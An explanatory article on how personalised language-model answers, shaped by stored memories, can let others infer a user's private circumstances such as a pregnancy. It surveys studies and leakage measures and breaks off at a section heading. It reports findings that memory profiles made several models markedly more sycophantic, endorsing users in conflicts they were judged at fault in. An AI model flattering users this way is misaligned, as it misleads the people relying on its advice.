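# How personalised answers from language models can reveal one user's circumstances to another

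## Personalised answers and who gets to see them

Assistants built on large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, tailor much of what they write to the person using them. A personalised answer is one whose content or form depends on the user context, meaning everything about the user that the model receives along with a request, such as stored memories, a profile, earlier messages and connected files. Part of that context concerns the user state, meaning the user's circumstances at the time of asking, such as a pregnancy, an illness, a debt or a religious observance. Tailoring makes answers more useful, but it also makes each answer evidence about the user, and other people often read these answers.

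Suppose a woman has told her assistant that she is pregnant but has told nobody at work. A colleague organising a team dinner writes to ask what she can eat. The assistant, which handles her messages, accepts the invitation and asks for pasteurised cheese and no alcohol. The colleague may well infer from these requests that she is pregnant, even though the reply never uses the word.

### How a fact about the user reaches the answer

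A trained model is, for most purposes, the same for every user. Its numerical weights do not change when a user mentions a pregnancy, and by itself it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Memory is handled by software around the model, which records facts about the user during or after a conversation. When a new request arrives, this software selects the stored facts that look relevant and places them, as ordinary text, in the context window (the text the model takes as input), along with the developer's instructions and the request. The model then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing the probabilities for each token from everything in the window, including the tokens it has just produced.

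Because every token of an answer depends on the whole context window, a stored fact can alter an answer that never mentions it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) uses M(p, c) for the probability distribution over responses that a model M returns given a prompt p and a context c. If two users send the same prompt with contexts c₁ and c₂, and M(p, c₁) and M(p, c₂) are identical, a reader of the answer learns nothing about which context produced it. Any difference between the distributions gives the reader some evidence, and Fairoze's group found such differences even in replies to requests unrelated to the private fact.

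According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the context can come from past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT searches these sources only where they are likely to improve a response. It can also use remembered details in its web search queries, such as a dietary preference to narrow a search for restaurants.

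The way ChatGPT stores facts about users has changed since OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024. At first, it saved items during the conversation and relied on strong hints such as the word "remember". In April 2025 the company added a background process that draws on the chat history, and in June 2026 it announced a much larger version in *Dreaming*, which shows answers to the same questions with and without memory. One user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, the answer is a tour of the well-known sights. With memory, it favours wildlife photography, makes strong air-conditioning a requirement for any hotel, and advises against food halls on the first night because the user dislikes cramped solo seating. The user included none of these preferences in the request. Another user asks for take-out that is still open, and the answer opens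 with the name of the user's home neighbourhood. OpenAI presents both answers as successes, which they are for the user, and its evaluations reward the model for using stored context correctly. But anyone the user shares the itinerary with also sees the user's preferences.

### What assistants store

An answer can draw on a sensitive fact only if the system holds it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users, nearly all in Europe and the United States. The participants obtained their ChatGPT histories using their right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and then donated them. The histories log each use of the tool that writes memories, so the researchers could recover each stored entry and the user's message just before it.

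The researchers found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 people. Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT created the rest without one. The researchers searched by keyword, so they would have missed requests in unusual words, but hardly enough to change the finding that most entries were created without a request.

Personal data, as the GDPR defines it, appeared in 28% of the entries, and 7% contained special-category data, which includes data on health and religion. Among participants, 54% had at least one special-category entry and 35% had health information stored. OpenAI's documentation said the system was trained not to save sensitive information unprompted. The percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample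 of 100 entries.

A second automated check rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased by the user and 14% as logical inferences, with weaker support for the rest. When one participant asked for bands like Nirvana, the entry recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Similarly, a question about prenatal vitamins could produce an entry about a pregnancy that the user had never mentioned, even to the assistant.

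A larger study of users elsewhere found almost the same pattern in who creates memories. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and detected no request behind 95% of them. They classed 41% of entries as health information, but this figure needs more caution. Of those 2,899 entries, 62% recorded an age, gender or occupation, classed as background to a health question. At least 1,600 of them also received the lowest risk score, which the researchers' scale defines as no personal health data or a purely general query. Stigmatised conditions, a category that includes reproductive health, accounted for 135 entries, about 2% of the total.

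Both studies describe the older list of saved memories. By September 2026 OpenAI had replaced that list by default with a summary that hides individual entries, and Zaman and Hoque could no longer find the entries in the data that users export. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the count in the same way on the current system. According to OpenAI, the summary may also omit details that the memory feature can still use, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

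### From the answer back to the user

The assistant's reply to the colleague is an example of inferential leakage, in which an answer leaves out a sensitive fact but lets the reader work it out. In direct disclosure, the answer states the fact, as it would have if the assistant had told the colleague that its user is pregnant and must avoid soft cheese. A filter that looks for "pregnant", "prenatal" and similar words would block that statement but not the actual reply.

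The reader works from cues, which are details that make one explanation of the user's circumstances more likely than another. A request for no alcohol fits a driver, an observant Muslim, a person on antibiotics and anyone who dislikes wine. A request for pasteurised cheese fits far fewer people, and colleagues who read both requests together are likely to guess that the sender is pregnant. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists both details among the pregnancy cues found in assistants' replies. A wrong guess can also do harm. A transplant patient on drugs that weaken the immune system might send the same reply, and her colleagues might congratulate her on a pregnancy.

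This kind of inference is older than language models. In *Betrayed by Your Ads!* (2012), Castelluccia, Kaafar and Tran tried it on Google's display ads. Google chose many of these ads using a profile of interests inferred from the websites a person had visited. The researchers took the browsing histories of 40 volunteers, let Google build a profile from the first 30 sites in each, then visited more sites and collected the ads. They discarded ads that matched the page or went to everybody, sorted the rest into interest categories, and compared those categories with the profile Google had built.

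In one version of the experiment, the further sites had little to do with the volunteer's interests, as when a person who reads about hobbies at home browses only for work at the office. From the ads on 15 such sites, the researchers inferred a list of broad interests, such as travel. The list was 79% correct and covered 58% of the interests in the volunteer's real profile. A list inferred from the sites alone was 14% correct and covered 9%. For exact sub-categories, the list inferred from ads was only 13% correct and covered 12%. An employer watching the office network could still learn about broad interests that an employee pursued only at home. Castelluccia and colleagues concluded that any personalised content, such as news, searches and recommendations, leaks interests in the same way.

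Language models have since made this guessing easier. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to analyse about 435,000 ads that 891 Australian Facebook users had seen. With no training for the task, the model identified the party preference of 40% of users, compared with 20% for random guesses weighted by national statistics. It predicted exact income bracket no better than always choosing the most common one. Ads come from a fixed stock and thousands of people may see the same one, whereas an assistant writes each reply for one person and can fit several cues into a sentence.

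### How another person comes to learn it

Often the other person reads the answer itself. The assistant sent it to the colleague, and a friend might receive a screenshot or a link to the conversation. Below some responses, ChatGPT shows the user which past chats, saved memories or emails contributed. OpenAI omits this list when the user shares the conversation by link, so the recipient does not see the underlying records. The text of the answer does not change, however, so the recipient may read a menu without soft cheese and see no sign that a stored memory shaped it. The user may also miss the connection, since the list does not always show every factor.

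Two people may also share one assistant, through a household account, a kitchen tablet or a group chat. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains memory with the example of someone who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. On a shared account, someone else may be asking about lunch. If the pregnant woman's brother asks the kitchen tablet to plan a cheese board and it leaves out Brie, he has a clue to her pregnancy even though nobody sent him anything. In a group chat, a single reply has to be appropriate for everyone present, and researchers have begun to build separate tests for this problem.

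The other person may also use only their own assistant, which draws on something the first user's data has shaped. A company might give its employees' assistants a shared memory, from which the colleague's assistant retrieves the woman's diet when he asks it to book the restaurant. Several users' requests may pass through one cache, a store of earlier results that saves computation, and a fault there can show one account's material to another. Providers also train new models on conversations. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on, but by default it does not train on content from business workspaces. In these cases the pregnant woman has not sent or shown the other person anything, so she has no message to check before it is sent.

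Some of these flows are harmless, and some are what the user wants, since a caterer has to know what to serve. The usual theory for telling them apart is contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum developed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. On this view, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it, including norms about what is appropriate to reveal there and who may pass it on. Nissenbaum (2007) gives the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as long-standing examples. The theory considers whom the information concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. A woman may tell her midwife that she is pregnant, and the midwife may tell a hospital. If a dinner reply reveals the pregnancy to a colleague, it breaks the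 terms on which she confided it, even if the reply is accurate and helpful. The theory gives less guidance where norms have yet to form, and few people have settled expectations of an assistant that writes in their name. Zaman and Hoque place the breach earlier, in the memory itself, because a user who mentions a symptom in one chat expects it to stay there, but the system turns it into a lasting trait that it can bring into later conversations.

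## How much answers change with the user's circumstances

Several research groups have measured how much a user's circumstances change an assistant's answers by asking the same question and varying only what the model is told about the user. Most were studying bias, flattery or safety and did not test what a reader could infer from the answers, which has to be measured separately. But their results show how large the differences are and when they appear. Many experiments varied lasting traits such as age, gender or wealth, but some varied illness and distress.

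### Telling a real change from chance

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks others more often.

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, comparing one answer written with a pregnancy in the context to one written without it proves very little. Suppose an assistant leaves soft cheese off a party menu in 30% of runs when its context contains nothing about the user, and in 90% when the context mentions a pregnancy. A researcher who compares one menu of each kind will miss the effect about a third of the time, because the menus will either both include soft cheese or both leave it out. Two menus written without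 the pregnancy will differ on soft cheese 42% of the time, although nothing about the user has changed.

Repeated sampling shows how much answers vary when the user stays the same, so that this variation isn't mistaken for an effect of the user's circumstances. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, drew three answers to every prompt at a temperature of 1. They counted a difference between groups of users only if it was larger than the variation within each group would explain. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, first measured how much a model's reasoning changes between runs without any memory, and called this the noise floor. They also put filler words, blank space or stray punctuation in front of the question, and found no significant rise above that floor. This check matters because even a meaningless change to a prompt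 can alter the probabilities of a model's answers.

### Questions with the same right answer for everyone

Some questions have nothing to do with the user. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, gave 15 models a psychological test that asks what a person in a short scenario feels. In one item, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the correct answer is joy. Before testing the models, the researchers dropped nine of the 42 scenarios because annotators thought the right answer might reasonably vary with a person's background. They wrote 30 user profiles, each in an advantaged version (wealthy and well connected) and a disadvantaged one, and gave the model a profile before each question.

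Adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 90.9% of the questions correctly without a profile, 80.1% with an advantaged profile and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one. Llama 3.2 90B fell from 84.9% to 64.9% and 62.2%. In both models, most of the drop came from having any profile, and whether the user was rich or poor made a difference of less than three points. The gap between advantaged and disadvantaged profiles reached about five points in DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Only 33 questions were left in the test, so each is worth about three points and these gaps may come from a few questions. A drop of half a point in Phi-4-mini was also statistically significant, so significance is a poor guide to the size of the effect here.

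*DRIFTLENS* looked at the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The researchers chose 422 open questions, such as how to handle a dispute at work, for which annotators agreed that the asker's traits should not matter. They then told four models one fact about the user from one of ten categories, including age, occupation and disability. A separate model labelled each step of the reasoning with one of 11 kinds of value, such as preventing harm or caring for feelings. To compare two chains of reasoning, the researchers lined up the labels as closely as possible, counted the mismatches and divided by the length of the longer chain. Zero means that both chains appealed to the same values in the same order.

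All ten categories moved the reasoning of all four models beyond the noise floor. The researchers express the size of the shift as Cohen's d:

d = (average drift with the fact − average drift without it) / spread of the drift scores

The values ranged from about 0.35 to 0.98. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a run with the fact shows more drift than a run without it about 60% of the time at the low end and 76% at the high end, compared with 50% if the fact had no effect. Being transgender and having a disability were among the strongest influences in nearly every comparison. The final answers often still looked plausible, and recipients usually see the answer without the reasoning, so some of this drift may never reach anyone else.

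To check that their measure could detect a large effect, the researchers also tested short disclosures of major life events, including serious illness, bereavement and job loss. Such events resemble a pregnancy or a debt much more than age or occupation does. The disclosures raised drift by 78% over the noise floor in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 23% in the smaller Qwen3-4B. Part of that rise may be appropriate, because the annotators had screened the questions for relevance to lasting traits but not to major life events.

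Finance is a harder test, since a user's aims should affect the advice but not the reading of the evidence. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models passages from 3,575 annual and quarterly reports by large US companies. For each report, the model returned two scores between −1 (pessimistic) and +1 (optimistic): an evidence score, which the instructions defined as a neutral reading, and a personalised score, which was allowed to take account of the user. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the ordinary randomness in a model's output.

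When a model played a particular kind of investor, such as a short seller (who profits if the price falls), its evidence score moved by 0.20 on average. The average shift ranged from 0.02 to 0.40 across models. The role also influenced which passages the software retrieved, which could explain some of the shift. But 69% of the shift remained when every investor type read identical passages, so the models were mostly interpreting the same evidence differently.

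The researchers then tested a neutral analyst serving a user whose profile described the same outlook, which is closer to how an assistant's memory works. The shift for the short seller's outlook shrank by 51% to 87%, depending on the model. To measure how much of the profile's influence still reached the neutral reading, they calculated e/(e + p), where e is the profile's effect on the evidence score and p is its effect on the personalised score. A value of zero would mean that the profile had no effect on the evidence score. The average was 0.19, with a range from 0.05 to 0.37, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The remaining shift was two to four times larger for small companies than for large ones, perhaps because the models had less information about small companies and relied more on the user's outlook.

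### Advice and referrals

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real user profiles because artificial ones can exaggerate an effect. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges put their everyday questions to the study's chatbot, sending about 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from forum posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted the answers that did not suggest any fault on the user's part.

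Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised that share by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 25 points more agreeable with the full conversations but did not change significantly with the profile.

Little of this seems to have depended on who the student was. The researchers found no significant link with gender, political views or how well the model had grasped the student's personality. Conversations that contained nothing about the user also raised agreement, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. A recipient who noticed unusual flattery might guess that the assistant had a long context, but would learn little else about the user. A control condition should therefore contain other material of similar length, not just an empty context.

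Political explanations matched users' views more closely when the model could work out their politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each described policies on topics such as abortion and taxes, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each text matched their own views. Adding the conversations made no significant difference to the average rating. But the students also scored the accuracy of the model's guess about their politics on a five-point scale, and each extra point came with a match rating 0.20 higher for Claude and 0.12 higher for GPT. The shift is small, but it is towards the user's real opinions, so the text contains some information about them.

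Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, wrote 840 first-person messages about 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, at four levels from no symptom to severe, and sent them to eight models. Every model referred users to a therapist, doctor or helpline much more often for a mild symptom than for none. Further increases in severity raised referrals in some models and made little difference in others. The models mentioned therapists and helplines more often for emotional symptoms such as sadness, and doctors more often for physical ones such as dizziness.

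A recipient can easily notice a recommendation to see a therapist, and a mild symptom is enough to produce one. But the recommendation is weak evidence that the user has a symptom, because every model also recommended a therapist after some messages that mentioned none, including one in which the user said their energy levels had not changed much.

Other parts of the context also affected referrals. An earlier message in which the user described coping well with a difficult event lowered them in six of the eight models. Instructions to play a fictional character lowered them in all eight, by more than half in most. The same disclosure can therefore change the answer clearly in one conversation and hardly at all in another.

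### How the model learns about the user

Weeber and colleagues tested this sensitivity most thoroughly, conveying a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models in six ways. Four used either a name typical of the group or an explicit statement, in either the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) or the user's message. The other two supplied an earlier conversation, written either by a real person from the group or by a language model. The models gave more than 10 million responses to 1,666 questions about medicine, law, morality, politics and salaries.

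Eight sets of questions and three traits gave 24 places where groups of users might receive different answers. A name in the system prompt produced significant differences in only one of them, real conversations in nine, and an explicit statement in the user's message in 20. When the prompt stated the user's age, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older people and told them to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often. On two sets of questions, the difference between Black and White users reversed when the model read an explicit statement instead of a conversation. A study that used only one of the six methods could have reported that answers varied greatly with the user's traits or hardly at all, depending on the method.

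Weeber and colleagues offer two main explanations. Models seem to associate a user with a group less firmly when a name or writing style suggests it than when it is stated plainly. They may also treat the statement as a request to take the fact into account, even when it is irrelevant to the question. Position also seems to matter, since details in the user's message had more effect than details in the system prompt, which comes earlier. Previous work, however, had found more bias from the system prompt.

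The instructions that accompany a fact can affect the answer as much as the fact does. Jain and colleagues asked the model to personalise its answer when they supplied memory profiles, but not when they supplied full conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4, the profiles raised agreement by 33 points and the conversations by 2. In the financial experiment, the same outlook had much less effect when it described the user than when the model was told to adopt it as a role.

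These findings suggest that memory can make answers depend more strongly on the user's circumstances, and for longer. When an assistant stores a question about prenatal vitamins as an entry about a pregnancy, it turns a hint into an explicit statement, and explicit statements had the greatest effect in Weeber's tests. No experiment described here tested the same fact both as a hint and as a stored statement, so the size of the increase is unknown.

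The table below compares the six experiments. Their effects are on different scales, so the numbers do not rank the studies.

| Study | Models | What varied | Cases | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 2025 | 15 | Advantaged, disadvantaged or no profile | 33 questions, 30 profiles in two versions | Significant change in 11 models; Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.9% to 80.1% or 77.4% correct |
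| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | 4 | Ten categories of personal fact | 422 questions | Shift in reasoning of d = 0.35 to 0.98 |
| Asaad and colleagues | 12 | Investor outlook, as a role or a user profile | 3,575 company reports | Neutral score moved by 0.20 on average when the outlook was a role |
| Jain and colleagues | 5 | Real conversations or memory profiles of 38 users, unrelated text, or nothing | 10 conflicts, three answers per context | Up to 45 points more uncritical answers; no significant change in GPT 5.1 |
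| Benson and colleagues | 8 | Symptom and severity | 840 messages | Referrals rose sharply from no symptom to mild in all eight |
| Weeber and colleagues | 7 | Age, gender and ethnicity, conveyed in six ways | 1,666 questions, three answers per prompt | Significant differences in 1 to 20 of 24 comparisons |

### What users gain from personalised answers

An assistant that ignored its users' circumstances would sometimes give them dangerous advice. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. Another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. It typically gave answers a 5 when it had no information about the user, but a 3 when it rated the same answers for highly vulnerable people, who might have a low income and heavy debt and also be isolated or chronically ill.

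The researchers then wrote one, three or five facts about the user into the question and collected new answers. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, while scores for other users rose little or not at all. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they were most likely to mention, and the two lists largely overlapped. Even with five facts, a judge who knew nothing about the highly vulnerable users rated the answers about a point safer than a judge who knew their circumstances. The team did not check the model's ratings against those of human experts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

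A similar gap appears in real conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found 15,555 health conversations among those donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 5,657 of them, the user's earlier conversations had revealed something lasting about their health or circumstances. A judge model scored each of these 5,657 conversations twice on the scale from *Safe for Whom?*, once on its own and once with a profile built from the earlier conversations.

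In all four countries, 25% to 26% of the conversations that looked low-risk on their own were rated high-risk once the judge had information about the user. Only 6% to 10% of those that had looked high-risk were then rated low-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points. Fasting or heavy lifting may suit a healthy adult but can seriously harm someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery.

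Roy Chowdhury and Garimella scored only answers that ChatGPT had already given. Their result therefore shows that a safe answer often has to depend on the user, but it does not show that a model with the user's profile would have given a safe answer. In many of the high-risk cases they read, the user had already disclosed the relevant fact, and ChatGPT had adapted its tone and content but had not added a warning or a referral. The conversations with a usable history came from only 427 people and were riskier than average from the start, so the one-in-four figure does not apply to health conversations in general.

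Users do not necessarily prefer answers that use more of what the assistant knows about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one using entries from the participant's memory profile and the other without them. The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories.

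| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The averages combine very different results for each model. Under the middle instruction, people preferred the answers with memory from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro they chose the answer without memory almost twice as often as the one with it. The researchers selected the pairs in which memory changed the answer most, so the percentages do not describe everyday use. The answers with memory in these pairs are the most likely to reveal something about the user, because they differ most from what a stranger would have received. The researchers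 also asked participants to leave out sensitive information, so the study cannot show whether people want an assistant to use information about their illnesses or debts.

Automatic judges chose answers with memory much more often than the participants did. Among pairs with a clear human preference, people chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2, acting as judge, chose it 67% of the time. Training an assistant on such a judge's choices may make it use more personal context than its users like, and each extra detail could help anyone else who reads the answer infer the user's circumstances.

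The safety findings and the preference findings are compatible because they measure different things. Someone who asks for a training plan may dislike being reminded of last year's operation but still need a plan that avoids heavy lifting. Examples from a user's job may add nothing when they have asked for a general introduction to a subject.

### Dependence the task needs and dependence it does not

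An answer needs to depend on a user state when a competent answer to the same request would differ between people in that state and people who are not. For example, a meal plan has to take account of a pregnancy, but a judgement of how Kevin feels about his promotion or a neutral reading of a company's accounts does not have to take account of the user's income.

Researchers usually rely on people to judge which personal facts are relevant to a question. For *DRIFTLENS*, three annotators made this judgement for each fact, and the researchers discarded 13% of the cases as a result. In *InferPriv*, Huang and colleagues similarly label cues by whether the task requires them. Such judgements can be wrong. In Weeber and colleagues' study, doctors had checked that the correct answers to the medical questions did not depend on the user's gender, age or ethnicity. Yet Weeber and colleagues acknowledge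 that extreme tiredness and nausea can signal a heart attack in many women but are not an emergency for most men, so some of the differences they measured may be medically appropriate.

A single answer can also contain both kinds of dependence. Suppose a user asked for different working hours because of a disability, and wants to know how to respond to their manager's refusal. The answer should cover the law on disability at work, but the disability does not justify replacing practical advice with sympathy, which is the kind of change that *DRIFTLENS* was designed to detect.

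Training can sometimes make answers depend less on irrelevant personal facts without making them less helpful. Fang and colleagues trained three small models to prefer answers that ignored such facts. In the most successful version of Qwen3-4B, drift fell from 0.242 to 0.204 and the average helpfulness score rose from 2.50 to 2.79, but the score on a strict test of following instructions dropped from 53% to 47%. The researchers did not test this training on the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

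Dependence on the user's circumstances is harder to give up when the user needs it, because the same detail may both protect the user and reveal those circumstances to the recipient. The pregnant woman's assistant has to ask her colleague for pasteurised cheese so that she can eat safely. It doesn't have to ask for a seat near the toilets or an early end to the dinner unless she wants them. Either request would give the colleague another reason to suspect a pregnancy without making the food any safer.

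## Measuring what an answer gives away

When answers vary with users' circumstances, a single answer can reveal a little or a lot. To judge whether the sender of an assistant-written request for pasteurised cheese is pregnant, a colleague has to consider how often the assistant would write that request for a pregnant user, how often it would do so for anyone else, and how common pregnancy is among the people he deals with. Researchers quantify this reasoning in several ways, which can give very different results for the same reply.

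### The inference game

Fairoze and colleagues define leakage through a game in which a challenger holds a hidden context and an observer tries to guess one yes-or-no fact about it. They call the fact a predicate, written φ(c), which is 1 if the fact holds in context c and 0 otherwise. For the dinner reply, φ(c) is 1 when the context shows that the user is pregnant.

1. The challenger draws a model and a context at random and keeps the context hidden.
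2. The observer picks a prompt from an allowed set, and the challenger sends back one answer sampled from the model with that context.
3. They repeat the exchange until the observer has k answers, all produced with the same context.
4. The observer guesses 0 or 1, and wins if the guess equals φ(c).

If the allowed prompts are all ordinary questions about dinner, the observer can win only by using traces of the pregnancy in the answers. Accuracy is the probability that the observer wins.

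The observer's best strategy starts before the game. The observer writes some contexts that include a pregnancy and some that do not, sends the model prompts with each, and records the answers. These give an estimate of P(r | p, b), the probability of answer r to prompt p when the fact has value b. During the game, the observer multiplies the estimates for the answers received:

L_b = P(r₁ | p₁, b) × P(r₂ | p₂, b) × … × P(r_k | p_k, b)

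The observer guesses whichever value of b gives the larger product. A long reply rarely occurs twice, so counting exact matches does not work for ordinary text, and Fairoze's group instead trained a small language model to judge the answers. The rule also leaves out how common the fact is, so unless both values of b are equally likely at the start, the observer should multiply each L_b by the initial probability of b.

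### The dinner reply in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of users are pregnant, and a request for pasteurised cheese appears in 40% of their answers and 2% of other users' answers. Out of 1,000 users with one answer each, 50 are pregnant, and 20 of those send the request. Of the other 950, 19 send it. For a colleague who sees the request, the probability that the sender is pregnant therefore rises from 5% to about 51% (20 out of 39).

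Bayes' rule gives the same result in odds:

odds after the cue = odds before × (0.40 / 0.02) = (1 / 19) × 20 ≈ 1.05

A second, independent cue of the same strength multiplies the odds by 20 again, to about 21 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. An answer without the cue is weak evidence in the opposite direction and lowers the probability from 5% to about 3%.

### Advantage

Advantage is an observer's true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A colleague who guesses "pregnant" whenever he sees the cue correctly identifies 40% of pregnant users and wrongly flags 2% of the others, so his advantage is 0.38. An advantage of 0 would mean that the answers didn't help him, and 1 that he never made a mistake. The largest advantage any observer could reach is the total variation distance between the answers given to pregnant users and those given to others. This distance is half the sum of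 the absolute differences in each possible answer's probability between the two groups. *Bayes Security* (2020) uses this distance for the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart.

Advantage does not account for how common the fact is. According to *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), Yeom and colleagues defined it in 2018 for cases where both possibilities are equally likely. If half of all users were pregnant, the colleague would guess correctly 69% of the time using the cue, compared with 50% by chance. Doubling that 19-point gain gives the advantage of 0.38. But when only 5% are pregnant, always guessing "not pregnant" is right 95.0% of the time, and using the cue raises this to just 95.1%.

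*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in a second sense, to mean success with the output minus the best success without it. For the dinner reply, this difference is 0.001.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty on average. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives the standard definitions. The uncertainty about a secret S, called its entropy, is

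H(S) = sum over the possible values s of P(s) × log₂(1 / P(s))

and the information in an answer A is

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading the answer. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A pregnancy with a probability of 5% has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, because the colleague is already fairly sure of the answer. Reading the reply leaves about 0.23 bits on average, so the reply carries only about 0.05 bits.

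When the cue appears, the colleague's uncertainty rises to almost 1 bit, because he had been fairly sure that she was not pregnant and now thinks the odds are even. His average uncertainty falls only because the other 96% of answers make him slightly surer that their senders are not pregnant. In this example, the harmful answer therefore lowers the measured leakage.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. In the definition that Kulynych and colleagues use, a randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any set E of outputs,

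Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) mean stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Neighbouring datasets, x and x′, usually differ in one person's record. For an assistant, they could be two contexts that differ only in what they reveal about the pregnancy, which means every entry that hints at it must change. If three memories point to the pregnancy, a guarantee that covers the removal of one memory does not cover the pregnancy.

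With δ at zero, the dinner cue requires e^ε to be at least 0.40 / 0.02 = 20, so ε is about 3.0. A formula in *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) converts ε into a limit on what an observer can come to believe:

final probability ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−ε) × (1 − π) / π)

Here π is the probability before the observer sees anything. With an ε of 3.0 and a π of 5%, the limit is 51%, the same probability the colleague reached. With a π of 50%, the limit is 95%.

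Epsilon depends on the most revealing output, however rare it is. Testing cannot establish epsilon, because an unsampled phrase may have a larger ratio. The 3.0 calculated from one cue is therefore a minimum for the whole reply. Epsilon can also be hard to interpret. For the state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with an ε of 10.6, a standard analysis puts the upper limit on the increase in an attacker's success rate at more than 99 percentage points over the baseline. Kulynych and colleagues used more detail about the added noise and reduced that limit to 52 points.

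A personalised answer is supposed to depend on the user's data, so strictly limiting that dependence would remove much of the answer's value. Joint differential privacy, a variant of differential privacy for systems with many users, limits only how much one user's data can affect what the others receive.

### A small average and a near-certain disclosure

Smith shows that the average amount of information leaked can be a poor measure of risk. In one example, a program holds a random 64-bit number and prints it if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The program leaks only about 8.2 of the 64 bits on average, but one time in eight it reveals the whole number. Another program that always prints the last nine bits leaks more on average, yet an observer has almost no chance of guessing the other 55.

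Two dinner replies with independent cues also reveal little on average, at most about 0.11 bits together. But of the 50 pregnant users in every 1,000, eight will send the cue both times, and a colleague who sees both replies can be 95% sure that the sender is pregnant. These eight women hardly affect the average because fewer than one in 100 users sends two cues.

*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by scoring each output separately. The score is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output raises the probability of any value of the secret. A dinner reply with the cue raises the probability of pregnancy about tenfold and scores 3.4 bits, while a reply without it scores 0.03. A designer can then require that no replies, or very few, score above a limit. Unlike differential privacy, this score depends on an assumed initial probability.

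Another remedy is to measure how many people an observer can identify while making almost no false accusations. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that guess whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, because average accuracy does not show whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. A single dinner cue has a false positive rate of 2%, which is above that limit. If the colleague guesses "pregnant" only after seeing the cue in both replies, his false positive rate falls to 0.04%, and he still identifies 16% of the pregnant users.

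### Large changes and telling details

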